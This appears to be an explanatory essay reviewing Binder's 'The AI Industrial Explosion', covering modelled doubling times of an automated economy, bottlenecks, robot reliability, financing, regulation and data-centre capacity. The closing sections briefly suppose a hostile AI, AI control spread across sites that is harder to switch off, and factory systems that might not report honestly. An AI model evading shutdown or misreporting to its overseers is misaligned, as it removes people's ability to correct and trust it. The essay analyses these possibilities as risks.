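The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the maximum growth rate for any number of industries. Binder applied von Neumann's method to official American tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Other tables show the buildings and equipment they use. Each industry has to produce enough to supply the others, replace worn-out equipment and provide the new equipment that growth requires. The result is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if nobody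 consumes anything.

Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Investing much more would make little sense, since there would be nobody to work in the extra factories.

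The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds one complication at a time. These are the doubling times, in years:

| Assumptions, added to those above | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
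| Equipment takes a month to start work and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Replacing the workers makes little difference because Binder assumes cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks. Binder claims in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but according to the tables in his series, it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants ran as they do now.

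### Why the first doubling takes longest

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. The American economy makes far more consumer goods and services. To reach the maximum rate, it would have to raise machinery from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to 20%.

Suppose only 10 of the invented economy's 100 machines work in steel and machine-making, and the other 90 make consumer goods. If the 10 grow at 0.7 a year, they take 3.4 years to become 110, which, with the other 90, doubles the total to 200. The next doubling takes another year and a half, because the fast-growing industries now make up more than half of the economy.

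The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this change for 71 groups of American industries, while keeping people's consumption at today's level. It uses energy supply as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy supply would double in 2.4 years if plants ran around the clock and new equipment could be used immediately, or in four to five years with more realistic delays and rates of saving. If half of output went to investment and new equipment took half a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3.

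In the faster case, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Stripping or converting existing buildings and equipment speeds up the first doubling of energy supply by a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing. Converting car factories could help produce the first robots but would hardly speed up the growth of the whole economy. Binder expects a boom in the meantime, with machinery prices rising and factories perhaps hiring more people.

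### What the growth rates take for granted

All of this assumes AI that can do human jobs, including physical ones, at a competitive cost, and no such AI exists yet. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. His comment is fair, because the tables describe what would follow from full automation and contain no evidence about whether or when full automation will happen.

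Binder also assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. This is cautious in one respect, since an industry without people would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these and considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also lets industries return to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne, which becomes an advantage when robots do the work. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He is confident about removing the offices but much less so about how flimsy the equipment could be.

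### If people still have to do one task in twenty

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Suppose the economy's work consists of 20 tasks that each occupy the same number of people, and machines take over 19 of them. If everyone moves to the remaining task, it has 20 times as many workers as before, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. Those 4.3 doublings would take about six years in Binder's faster case, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining task by then.

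The economists Jones and Tonetti build a model with "weak links", in which every task is essential and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. This is compatible with Binder's calculation, because twenty times today's output is also finite. How much a weak link matters depends on how much output can grow before the link limits it.

Twentyfold growth is the most favourable case, because it requires every worker to be able and willing to do the remaining task. If half of them stayed in jobs such as teaching and nursing, output could grow only tenfold. If the task took skills that only one worker in ten could learn, output could only double. The tacit knowledge of chipmakers might be such a bottleneck. Even in the most favourable case, a hostile AI would need more people for the remaining task as its industry grew.

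### Slow adoption, repairs and scarce inputs

In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives the examples of delivery robots and driverless cars, which suggest that machines spread slowly even after they work. Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He considers a delay of a few years trivial when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Binder is probably right about the eventual size of the economy, but a few years would matter a great deal to a government that needed time to notice a dangerous system and respond.

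Lee also worries about robots that constantly break down. In the two-industry economy, if every machine wore out within a year, 100 machines would make only 80 new ones before they all failed, so the economy would shrink. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, however, most of the equipment is buildings, furnaces and other machines that last for years. Making robots therefore accounts for only 1.4% of output, and robots that lasted one year instead of ten would slow growth but not stop it.

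A robot that breaks down can also stop the work around it. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability. The robot maker Agility says it has achieved this in some specific applications, but not with general-purpose robots. Binder's tables leave out such stoppages unless they already happen in today's factories.

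Most minerals are a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much poorer ores would barely slow growth, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil is scarcer, and building enough industry to quadruple the economy would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that, with plants running around the clock, switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this estimate allowed for only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed that this was too little.

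Another reader suspected that makers of the most advanced chips could not double their production every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could offset long waits by expanding more. But he admitted that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a serious weakness, because the tables group products by industry and measure most of them in dollars. They cannot show, for example, that many advanced chip factories depend on a machine that only one company makes.

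### Who would pay for it, and who would allow it?

The investment could start small. In a simplified model by Binder, investors put part of American output into a separate industry that runs without people and reinvests everything it makes. If they invested 13% of output each year, total output would double in about five years. If they invested only 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve. The difference is modest because most of the growth comes from the industry's own reinvestment. A single large company could therefore start such an industry if it had the technology, although twelve years would give other investors plenty of time to overtake it.

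The owners could also spend the output instead of reinvesting it. One reader asked who would buy the goods if people did not want more. Another replied that rival owners might put the output into an arms race, which has no natural limit. In Binder's example, two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years.

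He argues that the same kind of rivalry would prevent governments from holding back growth for long. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state, and if the United States banned them, China might not. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots.

This shows how strong the temptation would be, but not that every country could give in to it. A small country that welcomed the robots would still need advanced chips and machine tools, which come from a few companies in a few countries. The governments of those countries could block these exports. That would work best in the first years, before the new industry could make its own chips and tools.

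### Can one data centre keep up?

In Binder's model, the AI that controls the robots runs in data centres, which grow in number along with the rest of industry. One of today's largest sites could plan every movement for about 3.3 million robots. The 20 million robots of the fourth year would therefore need six such sites, and 300 million would need about 90.

A single site could try to grow at the same pace. If a one-gigawatt site doubled every year, it would draw about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years. If better chips let each megawatt serve twice as many robots every two years, the site would need only 32 gigawatts by then, which is still more than the world's largest power station can produce.

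The site could instead leave more decisions to the robots. At one instruction a minute, it could direct about 120 million of them, which would be enough until some point between the fourth and eighth years. After that, it could stop instructing individual robots and set targets for each factory, whose own computers would decide how to meet them. One site might then still direct an enormous industry, but only as a head office directs its branches, and it would depend on the factories' systems to report honestly and pursue the same goals.

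Spreading control over many sites would remove the limit on power and make the system harder to switch off. If copies of one AI with the same goals ran at all of them, they could act as a single planner. If the sites belonged to rival companies or governments, there would be several planners, and when each one started would matter. If each planner's production doubled every year, one with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its nearest rival.
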